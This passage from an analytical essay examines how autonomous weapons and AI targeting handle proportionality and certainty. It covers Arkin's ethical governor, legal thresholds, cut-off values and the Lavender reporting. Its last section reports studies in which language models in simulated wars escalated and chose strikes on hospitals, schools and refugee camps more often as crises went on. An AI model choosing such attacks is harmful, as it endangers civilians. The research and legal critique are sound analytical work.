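2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks a list of bans taken from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when to use force. Each ban is a logical formula, such as "target identified and target near a cultural landmark". If any of them is true, the governor blocks the attack and tells the operator why.
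3. **Obligation.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. If none does, the robot does not fire.
4. **Weapon and release point.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon. For every release point that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, it estimates the "carnage", and it keeps the point with the least. If even that is too much for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

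The obligation step is unusual because most rules on force only define when soldiers may shoot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is not enough for a machine. Before each mission, the operator must read every rule that could require killing and tick a box to accept it, which makes a person responsible for each reason the machine might have to fire.

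Cost-benefit reasoning returns when the governor searches for a weapon. The governor estimates damage to buildings and the number of civilian, enemy and friendly casualties, and its designers describe the calculation as working "in a utilitarian manner". A table then sets how much collateral damage each level of military necessity can justify.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
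|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers stressed that these values were hypothetical, but the form of the table still matters. The cap rises with the value of the target and disappears at level 5, where only the prohibitions protect civilians.

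### Two simulated strikes

Arkin's laboratory tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. By default, the drone's controller attacked every enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to stop.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a zone where it may attack, and it has identified them correctly. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the strike. The funeral itself plays no part in the decision, so this prohibition would not have protected the same soldiers if they had gathered around a grave in an open field.

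In the other, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and one of the rules of engagement requires it. The governor searches for a release point. It rejects points where a bomb would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, and points where it would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify it. It chooses a point that spares both buildings, and the strike goes ahead although it may kill the people in the taxi.

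The weapon data used in the search were also hypothetical, but they show how much depends on such details. In these data, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, damages structures within 500 feet of the impact, and harms civilians within 2,000 feet. A building can therefore count as undamaged while people beside it are in range, so the carnage estimate has to account for them.

These tests show that the logic works as intended when its inputs are correct. The designers called accurate identification of targets a "major assumption" and expected it to become possible eventually. The simulations could not show how often a real drone would mistake mourners for soldiers. Nallur makes a more basic objection, that no known governor can carry out the reasoning needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. This seems right, because the governor looks up a judgment that someone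 entered beforehand, which may not fit a situation that person did not foresee.

The prohibitions are also stricter for the machine than for its commanders. Arkin and colleagues would let a human override the law of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", after being warned and explicitly accepting responsibility, but would never let the machine do so.

### Rules of engagement as software

Recent projects keep the idea of a checkpoint between a proposed attack and the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing rules of engagement and the commander's intent as software clauses, which a legal officer would review before they run. For some kinds of attack, each designated officer would have a separately administered legal check, and every check would have to return "allow", so no single hacked or faulty component could authorize force. The paper uses a search-and-rescue drone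 as its example and leaves the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) applies written rules to a language model that plans the work of a security checkpoint. Its ten rules of engagement forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and require the system to try de-escalation before any force. If intent is ambiguous, the system must fall back on defensive monitoring. Operators cannot override the rules, a stricter limit than Arkin and colleagues proposed.

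These rules would stop the depot sentry from shooting a stranger merely because a convoy was waiting. They assign no values to outcomes and include no probabilities. But someone or something still has to decide when evidence "confirms" hostile intent and when intent is "ambiguous". Arkin's governor had an explicit certainty threshold that an officer could read and change, whereas a language model applies whatever threshold is implicit in its judgments. The rules are also instructions to the planner, and having a second language model check whether it followed them is a weaker guarantee than removing the lethal action from its options.

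### Coding the doctrine of double effect

Some researchers have tried to program a moral principle instead of a list of bans. The usual candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to a good end. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, turn it into conditions that a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by formal logic, can check:

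- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net utility is greater than some positive amount, γ.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not have to act at all.

Bringsjord and colleagues applied this to guns that lock themselves. In one simulation, a man tries to use a rifle against innocent people, and the software proves in less than a second that it must lock the weapon. In the other, police shoot an attacker to save four officers, and the software takes three seconds to prove that it must leave their guns unlocked. They left the condition about preferring not to act for future work, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different.

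A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Here the premises include who is innocent and what each person intends, which is information a sentry does not have. Huemer makes the same point about the doctrine itself, arguing that a rule against intentionally harming the innocent must specify how probable a person's innocence must be before the rule applies. The second condition also needs a measure of utility and a value for γ, so double effect limits a cost-benefit calculation but still requires one.

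Coded limits can also block actions they should allow. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a smart-home system that did not evacuate people from a fire at night because it used a coded version of double effect. The programmers had given "people are safe" a utility of 10 and "lights are on" a utility of −1, to represent the electricity used. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one, which double effect forbids.

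The sentry could fail in the same way. If its designers assign even a tiny negative value to an attacker's death, and that death is the means of saving the depot, the coded doctrine forbids the shot. The designers could fix this by listing "attacker stopped" as the means and "attacker dead" as a side effect. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward a similar fix, treating the use of electricity as a later consequence. That is sensible for light bulbs, but on a weapon it would let whoever draws the causal diagram make almost any killing permissible by redrawing it.

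Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that approval from the people affected is not enough, since many of them would have missed the problem. They recommend formal verification, which checks every possible run of a model of the software against a stated requirement. In earlier work, they verified a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in order of priority. Whenever it chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. This proved that the robot applied the ranking correctly, but not that the ranking was good.

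### Cases that no program can always decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no set of rules can resolve some dilemmas. They work through four variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens people on the track. In one, every choice harms someone. In another, a guard shoots a saboteur who was about to change her mind. In a third, the guard shoots her without knowing that the switch she is pulling has rusted solid. A human couldn't resolve these cases either, because there is no right answer or the necessary information is missing.

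In the last variant, there is a right answer and the robot has all the relevant information. The saboteur, apparently reformed, has written the software for a new railway switch and hands over the code. The robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train into the workers. Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always make this decision correctly.

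Englert and colleagues base their proof on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes any program's code, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop exactly when it did not stop, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. Englert and colleagues show that a perfect detector of sabotage would solve the halting problem, because a programmer can write switch software that misdirects a train exactly when some other program stops.

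In Englert and colleagues' military version, drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious. The theorem is sound, but it limits weapons less than the paper suggests. It rules out a program that is right in every case, but not one that never attacks a harmless convoy. A drone could test the convoy's software on one input after another and attack only after finding one that triggers the sabotage. It might search forever, and some malicious convoys would crash in the meantime, but it would kill nobody by mistake. Englert and colleagues concede that the cases where a program fails may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human would do better. They would prefer that nobody developed such weapons, and they worry that governments could cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as unavoidable errors. If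 states build the weapons anyway, Englert and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

For most weapons, the practical difficulty is writing adequate rules. Nallur points out that designers have to choose the rules in advance, and that a system built on them will struggle with situations the designers didn't foresee. Even simple contradictions between rules can make the system's behavior hard to guarantee.

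### Who sets the remaining numbers

Every workable design so far has to be given numbers, whether a cap, a certainty threshold, γ or a rating of military necessity. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) try to generate some of these numbers automatically. Their software runs many simulated situations and weights each criterion by how its scores vary. They designed it for testing plans before a commander chooses one, but add that an autonomous weapon could use it to decide whether to fire at a target.

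A criterion that hardly varies does little to separate the options, so Akay and colleagues accept that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes some sense for choosing between attacks, since a harm common to all of them cannot change which is best, but not for deciding whether to attack at all.

Akay and colleagues used made-up data to compare two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. One scored higher on "force protection" (15 against 8) and the other on "proportionality" (10 against 4). Two of their weighting methods gave the criteria roughly equal weight, and the scenario with more force protection ranked higher. A third method, which drew on an expert's expectations, gave proportionality 93% of the weight and reversed the result. This method gives a criterion more weight the further the simulation departs from what the expert expected, so the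 93% did not reflect how much the expert cared about civilians. An expert who had perfectly predicted the variation in proportionality scores would have reduced their weight to zero. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has already approved the scales behind the scores, and they conclude that human judgment remains important.

Fixed rules work best on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building is a hospital or whether a soldier has surrendered. If the sensors are right, a rule can prevent an attack however high the stakes, which no penalty can do. How much harm to bystanders is acceptable is a matter of degree, and a rule only moves that judgment to an earlier point, where people can at least read it and object. In the convoy simulation, a flat prohibition protected the hospital but not the people in the taxi. The governor's table would have forbidden the strike that put them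 at risk if someone had rated the convoy's importance at 1.

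## Does the law of war let civilian deaths be weighed as a number?

The law of war requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, but no treaty sets how many deaths a gain can justify. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, leaves the comparison to the people who plan and order attacks. Armies have still used numbers in the process, and software now supplies some of them.

### The treaty rules

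Under Article 50 of the protocol, if it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 creates a similar presumption for homes, schools and other objects that civilians normally use.

Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), the civilian harm "expected" from an attack must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that lawyers judge the decision to attack by what the attacker could have known beforehand, not by its outcome. A commander who had good reason to believe a building was empty does not break this rule if a family turns out to be inside.

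Besides target verification and warnings to civilians, Article 57 requires attackers to choose, as far as feasible, weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

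According to the ICRC, incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. An attack expected to kill three people can therefore be unlawful because a smaller bomb would have achieved the same result and killed nobody. A planner that only checked each strike against a limit on deaths would miss this, because the duty to take precautions requires comparing the strike with its alternatives.

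### How much doubt is too much?

A literal reading of Article 50 would prohibit attacking anyone whose status was at all uncertain. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that this reading would contradict the way states have always fought. Britain, for example, applies the presumption of civilian status only in cases of "substantial doubt", and says it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US Defense Department used to reject the presumption as a binding rule in its law-of-war manual, though it forbade attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. It revised the manual in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

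None of this settles how much certainty an attacker needs. Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, argue that there is no single answer, because a more valuable target justifies accepting more doubt. They express this as an inequality. An attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

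In this calculation, the probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it and by the strength of the link between that loss and the effect the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent leader achieves little if a capable deputy quickly takes over. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of a mistaken identification multiplied by the chance that the weapon works.

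For a single person, the weapon's chance of killing is usually the same whoever they are, so it cancels out. Let *p* be the chance that the identification is right, *V* the value of the effect, *n* the strength of the link, and *U* the harm done if the person is a civilian. The condition becomes

*pnV* > (1 − *p*)*U*, which is the same as *p* > *U* / (*U* + *nV*).

This is the same certainty formula used for the sentry, with *nV* as the benefit and *U* as the cost. Suppose *U* is 10. If killing a commander would disrupt an offensive, with *V* at 40 and *n* at 1, the attacker needs to be 20% sure. If a deputy would soon replace him and *n* falls to 0.25, the required certainty rises to 50%. For an ordinary fighter with *nV* at 1, it is about 91%.

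Schmitt and Schauss would object to these calculations. They call their ideas tentative, decline to name any threshold and warn against using the formulas mechanically. They also accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack. But a one-in-five chance can rest on solid evidence, so this minimum standard would not necessarily rule out the first attack, in which the victim is probably a civilian. Allowing that attack would be hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status.

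The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, sets a higher minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, how certain a soldier must be depends on the stakes. If three armed men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before attacking. If they seem about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief is enough. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. But his version has an advantage for anyone programming a weapon, because it can be written as a constraint with a minimum that applies however valuable the target is.

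Governments sometimes require more certainty than the law does. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target, and near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

### Why there is no exchange rate

The diplomats who drafted the protocol disagreed about whether to include a proportionality rule. Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025) that Romania, Iraq, Poland and several other states opposed the rule because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others thought a total ban on such attacks was unrealistic where soldiers and civilians are close together, and preferred some limit to none. Some delegates complained that the rule compared things with no common measure. The final text kept the comparison but replaced the draft's word "disproportionate" with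 "excessive".

Schmitt and Schauss take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance, so an attack does not become unlawful just because the civilian harm slightly outweighs the military advantage. If harm and advantage could be measured on one scale, the efficiency threshold would therefore forbid some attacks that proportionality allows.

Lawyers do not agree on how large the imbalance must be. In *'Excessive' ambiguity* (2012), Wright recalls asking a panel at a training course for US Army lawyers, before a deployment to Iraq, whether there was any consensus on what is "excessive". The panelists were a legal planner from the Israeli military, an ICRC adviser and an American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was just "unreasonable".

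Wright later proposed classifying both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, objects that this only moves the vagueness into the labels, and makes the same objection to the necessity table of Arkin's ethical governor.

A fixed rate would also have to account for how military advantage depends on the situation. Destroying a tank matters more if the tank is blocking the road for a major offensive than if it sits in a quiet sector, and matters very little if the enemy is about to surrender.

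Two scholars have nevertheless come close to proposing a rate. One of them, the legal scholar Luigi Daniele, argues that civilian harm counts as "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack expected to hit at least as many civilians as military targets would then be unlawful, whatever its advantage. Sari replies that harm of any amount is incidental when it is an undesired consequence of attacking a military target. Sari seems right about the text. Under Daniele's reading, an attack on a single tank that was shelling a town would be unlawful if it was expected to hit two civilians nearby.

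The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposes that a state should weigh its own soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at a rate of roughly one to one. Zając applies this rate to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways of clearing a building, the captain fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. Hurka's rate would allow the strike if it saved both wounded men, but not if two mothers with two children each had been inside. Commanders can rarely use such a rate because they seldom know how many lives an attack will save.

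The legal standard is the judgment of a reasonable commander, not a rate. In the *Galić* case about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a judgment must be reasonable as well as honest. A commander who unreasonably believes that a hill has great military value cannot use that belief to justify the deaths of the people living on it.

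The standard still leaves a wide range of acceptable answers, and the person choosing among them usually wants the attack to succeed. Zając cites research suggesting that commanders overestimate the advantage of their preferred moves. Haque would forbid any attack that is not clearly proportionate, but offers this as a moral standard stricter than current law.

### The stricter rule for police

Outside armed conflict, this balancing largely disappears. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms permit the intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so protecting property does not justify it, however valuable the property is. If the depot sentry worked under this rule, *D* could include the people sleeping near the ammunition but not the ammunition itself, and the sentry could shoot only if nothing less would save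 them.

The two systems also differ over who may be killed. In war, a soldier may attack a sleeping enemy soldier, because belonging to the enemy's forces is enough to make someone a target. A police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer, because the murderer poses no danger at that moment.

Responsibility under the police standard extends to those who prepare an operation. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers had shot dead in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three were about to detonate a car bomb, though the car contained no bomb. It still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because officials had passed on doubtful intelligence as though it were certain. The same reasoning would presumably apply to engineers and officials who set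 the cut-offs in an armed police robot.

### Can software do part of the test?

Zając accepts that no foreseeable machine can judge what is excessive, but argues that it may not have to. The proportionality test has three steps: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do them at different times. Commanders already rely on analysts and software for the first step, which Zając calls "physics, not ethics" because it predicts what an explosion will do to its surroundings.

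An autonomous weapon could then use a limit that people had set in advance. A commander would decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a strike on a named target, and the weapon would estimate the harm on arrival and call off the strike if the estimate was too high. The limit would need an expiry date because a target's military value can change. A house that is central to the enemy's defense may have no military value within an hour, though a rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as it does today.

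Zając goes further for tanks, artillery and other military hardware, proposing "price tags" for whole classes of target. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives a typical tank was worth in a given sector. The weapon would count only the minimum value of destroying a tank, so it should be more cautious than a human crew that could see a particular tank's importance.

Zając answers several critics of this idea. Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar station at a particular moment will be worth. Zając replies that a few hours' notice is often enough, and that artillery and torpedoes already involve a delay between firing and impact. Louise Doswald-Beck objects that one cannot say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that precision is impossible, but thinks reasonable people would nearly always call a hundred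 civilian deaths excessive for one tank, and would usually accept one death. This shows that some limits are clearly wrong, but it does not help a programmer who must give the weapon a single number choose between 3 and 15.

Another objection is that the three steps cannot be separated, because estimating harm already involves judgments about law and value. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso argues that the estimate must consider what kinds of civilians and civilian objects are at risk, and indirect effects such as deaths after a power cut. Zając rejects giving some civilians' lives more weight than others, but accepts that indirect effects should count and suggests that staff officers could load a list of hospitals, power plants and water works into the weapon beforehand.

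How the law treats probability is a harder problem for Zając. Suppose a strike has a 30% chance of bringing down a building and killing the 20 civilians inside, and would otherwise harm nobody. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply the two numbers and count 6 expected deaths. They report that most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reject discounting deaths by their probability. Those experts would count all 20 deaths if the attacker reasonably expected the collapse, and none if the collapse was only speculative. The experts behind a Harvard manual on air warfare would count only harm that is more likely than not, so they would count no deaths here.

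Lawyers also disagree about which indirect harm counts. The US manual excludes "remote" harm because it is hard to predict, whereas Schmitt and Schauss would include any that the attacker could foresee. Sari quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that some recent interpretations define military advantage generously while leaving out long-term harm to civilians.

The steps can probably still be separated, but only after someone has settled these questions for the software. The person who decides whether 6 deaths are excessive has to know what that figure excludes.

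### Damage estimates and cut-off values

Under the US military's procedure for estimating collateral damage, analysts consider the weapon, the distance from the blast, the population density and the strength of nearby buildings. They first look for a way to keep civilians outside the danger area, perhaps with a smaller bomb or a different fuse. If they cannot find one, they estimate casualties from the size of the affected area and the number of people usually there at that time of day. For example, suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square meters of housing that holds 5 people per 1,000 square meters at night and 2 by day. About 10 people would be in danger at night and 4 by day. Analysts then adjust for the chance that someone there would be killed.

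The non-combatant cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. Political leaders or top commanders set it for each campaign, and sometimes for each kind of target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them, the *New York Times* reported that July.

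In the later war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the values were usually lower. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, as saying that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30 but a low-level commander's value was typically zero. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

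Officers can use a cut-off for expected civilian deaths in two ways. They can treat it as a trigger for review, so that a strike above the number goes to a more senior officer and a strike below it must still pass the ordinary proportionality test. Or they can treat it as permission to carry out any strike below the number without further weighing. If the cut-off is 10, an attack expected to kill 8 civilians in order to destroy one truck needs no higher approval. The officer in charge may still have to refuse it, but an officer who treats the cut-off as permission will not consider doing so.

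Scott Graham's *The Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value* (2018) defends the use of such a value in the war against Islamic State as lawful. The defense is persuasive if expected deaths above the value trigger further review, since nothing in the protocol prevents an army from adding a layer of review. It is much weaker if the value is used to permit any strike that falls below it. Article 57 requires attackers to refrain from "any attack" expected to cause excessive harm, and a number fixed for a whole campaign does not reflect the military advantage of a particular strike.

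US joint targeting doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018, but the underlying approach remained. In 2019, Schmitt and Schauss wrote that damage estimates still determined who must approve a strike. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it set up a center to support the plan. In 2025, the Trump administration moved to close the center.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of such numbers being used with AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

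According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar patterns in other people's communications. Analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army authorized officers to adopt the system's lists. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

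Before authorizing a strike on a suspected junior militant, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and reported having "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. A separate program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

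The officers' accounts conflict with every theory of certainty described above. Schmitt and Schauss's formula requires more certainty for attacking a low-ranking fighter than a commander, because the fighter has less military value. In Gaza, the army checked junior suspects the least, and one officer defended this by saying they were not worth an analyst's time. By B.'s account, the army also attacked at a lower rating on days without enough targets, so the certainty it required depended on how many targets it had left.

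Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. recalled that the limit later dropped to 5 and then rose again. The army authorized more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. One officer said it authorized about 300 in the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

The officers said the number applied to junior militants regardless of their importance, and nobody weighed each case. This resembles Zając's price tags, but Zając proposed those for tanks and other hardware with a known minimum value, not for people. If the account is accurate, the number served as permission for up to that many civilian deaths, and the legal problem would remain even if the army had set it at 5.

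The officers also said that the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive bombs. That raises a separate question under Article 57, which requires attackers to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. A real shortage of guided bombs can limit what is feasible, but it would not excuse a strike whose expected harm was excessive.

The Israeli military rejected much of this. It denied that any such kill list existed and described its systems as "auxiliary tools" for officers. It said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that officers assess the expected advantage and collateral damage of each attack.

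Later reporting supported the central claim about numbers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation by several reporters, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The figures below show how unusual that was.

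| Campaign and target | Civilian deaths that officers could ordinarily risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US-led war on Islamic State, low-level commander | Typically 0 | +972 Magazine |
| Israel, earlier wars with Hamas | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Israel from October 7, 2023, any fighter | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Israel from November 2023, low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat | Half the earlier limit | Kingsley |

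A second order, on October 8, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called it a precaution. Schmitt, whom the newspaper consulted, said that mid-ranking officers might take it as a quota to fill. The army removed this limit two days later, which left no cap on the total, because a limit of 20 for each strike does not restrict the number of strikes.

The evidence on Lavender is more mixed. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to the newspaper as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which sounds more modest than a machine that rates a whole population. Three officers said some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. Other units confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. The military denied that relying on Lavender alone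 was ever its policy, and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. The 20-second figure comes from B. and may not apply to other units. Experiments on human review are needed to show whether such brief approval can catch errors.

The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7. It called the conflict unprecedented, pointed to Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians, and said its methods complied with the law.

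The newspaper also found that the estimates of civilian harm were often crude. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to work out what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If a building had 40 residents before the war and its sector was 75% empty, the estimate would be 10 people, which is below a limit of 20. The actual number might be 60 if displaced relatives had moved in.

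Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These estimates were weakest on who was at home, though calculating a bomb's effects may well be physics, as Zając says. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its reviews after strikes, so its officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the estimates were.

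## What do language models choose when deadly force is an option?

Militaries have begun to use general-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots, to draft and compare plans. Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building a US system called Thunderforge to "produce draft operations plans and orders" and run war games on them (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts that cover planning and targeting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that language models suit this work because they can turn a commander's intent into a list of tasks and keep gathering information until they reach the goal.

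A language model contains no number like the depot sentry's *W*, so researchers have to infer from its choices how much weight it gives to a life.

### Ninety simulated crises

Researchers usually have a model play a country's leader and pick actions from a list. Rivera and colleagues tried this with five models in 2024. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Drinkall adapted Rivera's code to study which targets models attack.

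In Drinkall's scenario, a country called Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbor Eastland, and four other countries have to decide how to respond. The same language model plays all six countries. On each of 14 days, every country chooses up to three actions, and the next day's briefing summarizes the consequences. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

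The list has 30 actions. Fifteen involve no attack, such as waiting, peace talks, a ceasefire or sanctions. The other fifteen are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" objects such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets (a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area). The law of war has no dual-use category, since an object is either a military objective or not, but strikes on these objects usually call for a careful proportionality judgment. The civilian options are explicit. For example, the refugee camp option mentions "extensive civilian harm", so a model that picks it has not mistaken the camp for a military target.

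Drinkall measured harm by giving each strike on a dual-use or civilian target a simulated non-combatant casualty value. The value is the average death toll of the three deadliest attacks on that type of target between 2015 and 2024 in a database of armed conflicts. The three hospital attacks killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so a hospital strike has a value of 210. A bridge has a value of 5. These figures are rough, and the paper gives a refugee camp a value of 64 in one list and 86 in another. Strikes on military targets have no value, so the measure leaves out civilians who die in an attack on an airbase.

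| Average per crisis, unless stated | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value per strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value per strike, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Drinkall counts any crisis with a civilian strike as a breach of the principle of distinction, but notes that only people can break the law of war. The region had little effect on civilian strikes. With 30 crises per model, the difference in the number of civilian strikes is statistically reliable only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

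Six countries with three actions a day can make 252 choices in a crisis. A model that chose at random from the list would have hit about 42 civilian objects, while LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47. All three models therefore strongly avoided civilian targets but did not treat them as forbidden, which is how a planner would act if it had a high penalty for hitting them rather than a constraint against it.

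Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five because the models chose deadlier kinds of target. For example, nine strikes on power stations, worth 10 each, and one on a hospital would average 30. The rise does not show that the models knowingly accepted more deaths per strike, because the descriptions on the list give no casualty figures. The chance that a crisis included a civilian strike on a given day rose from 2.5% early on to 25.3% in the last five days, and to 47.3% for LLaMA-3.1.

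Drinkall's data don't show what caused the rise. Each briefing listed the earlier strikes, so the models may have been continuing a pattern, or they may have been responding to a worsening war. The briefings also told them how many of the 14 days had passed, and later experiments suggest that a deadline can have a large effect.

Ignorance of the law is an unlikely explanation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o answered 95.4% correctly and Gemini 2.5 94.1%. One question describes a strike that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model that knows these rules can choose it without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, so a correct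 answer doesn't show that the model would follow the rules.

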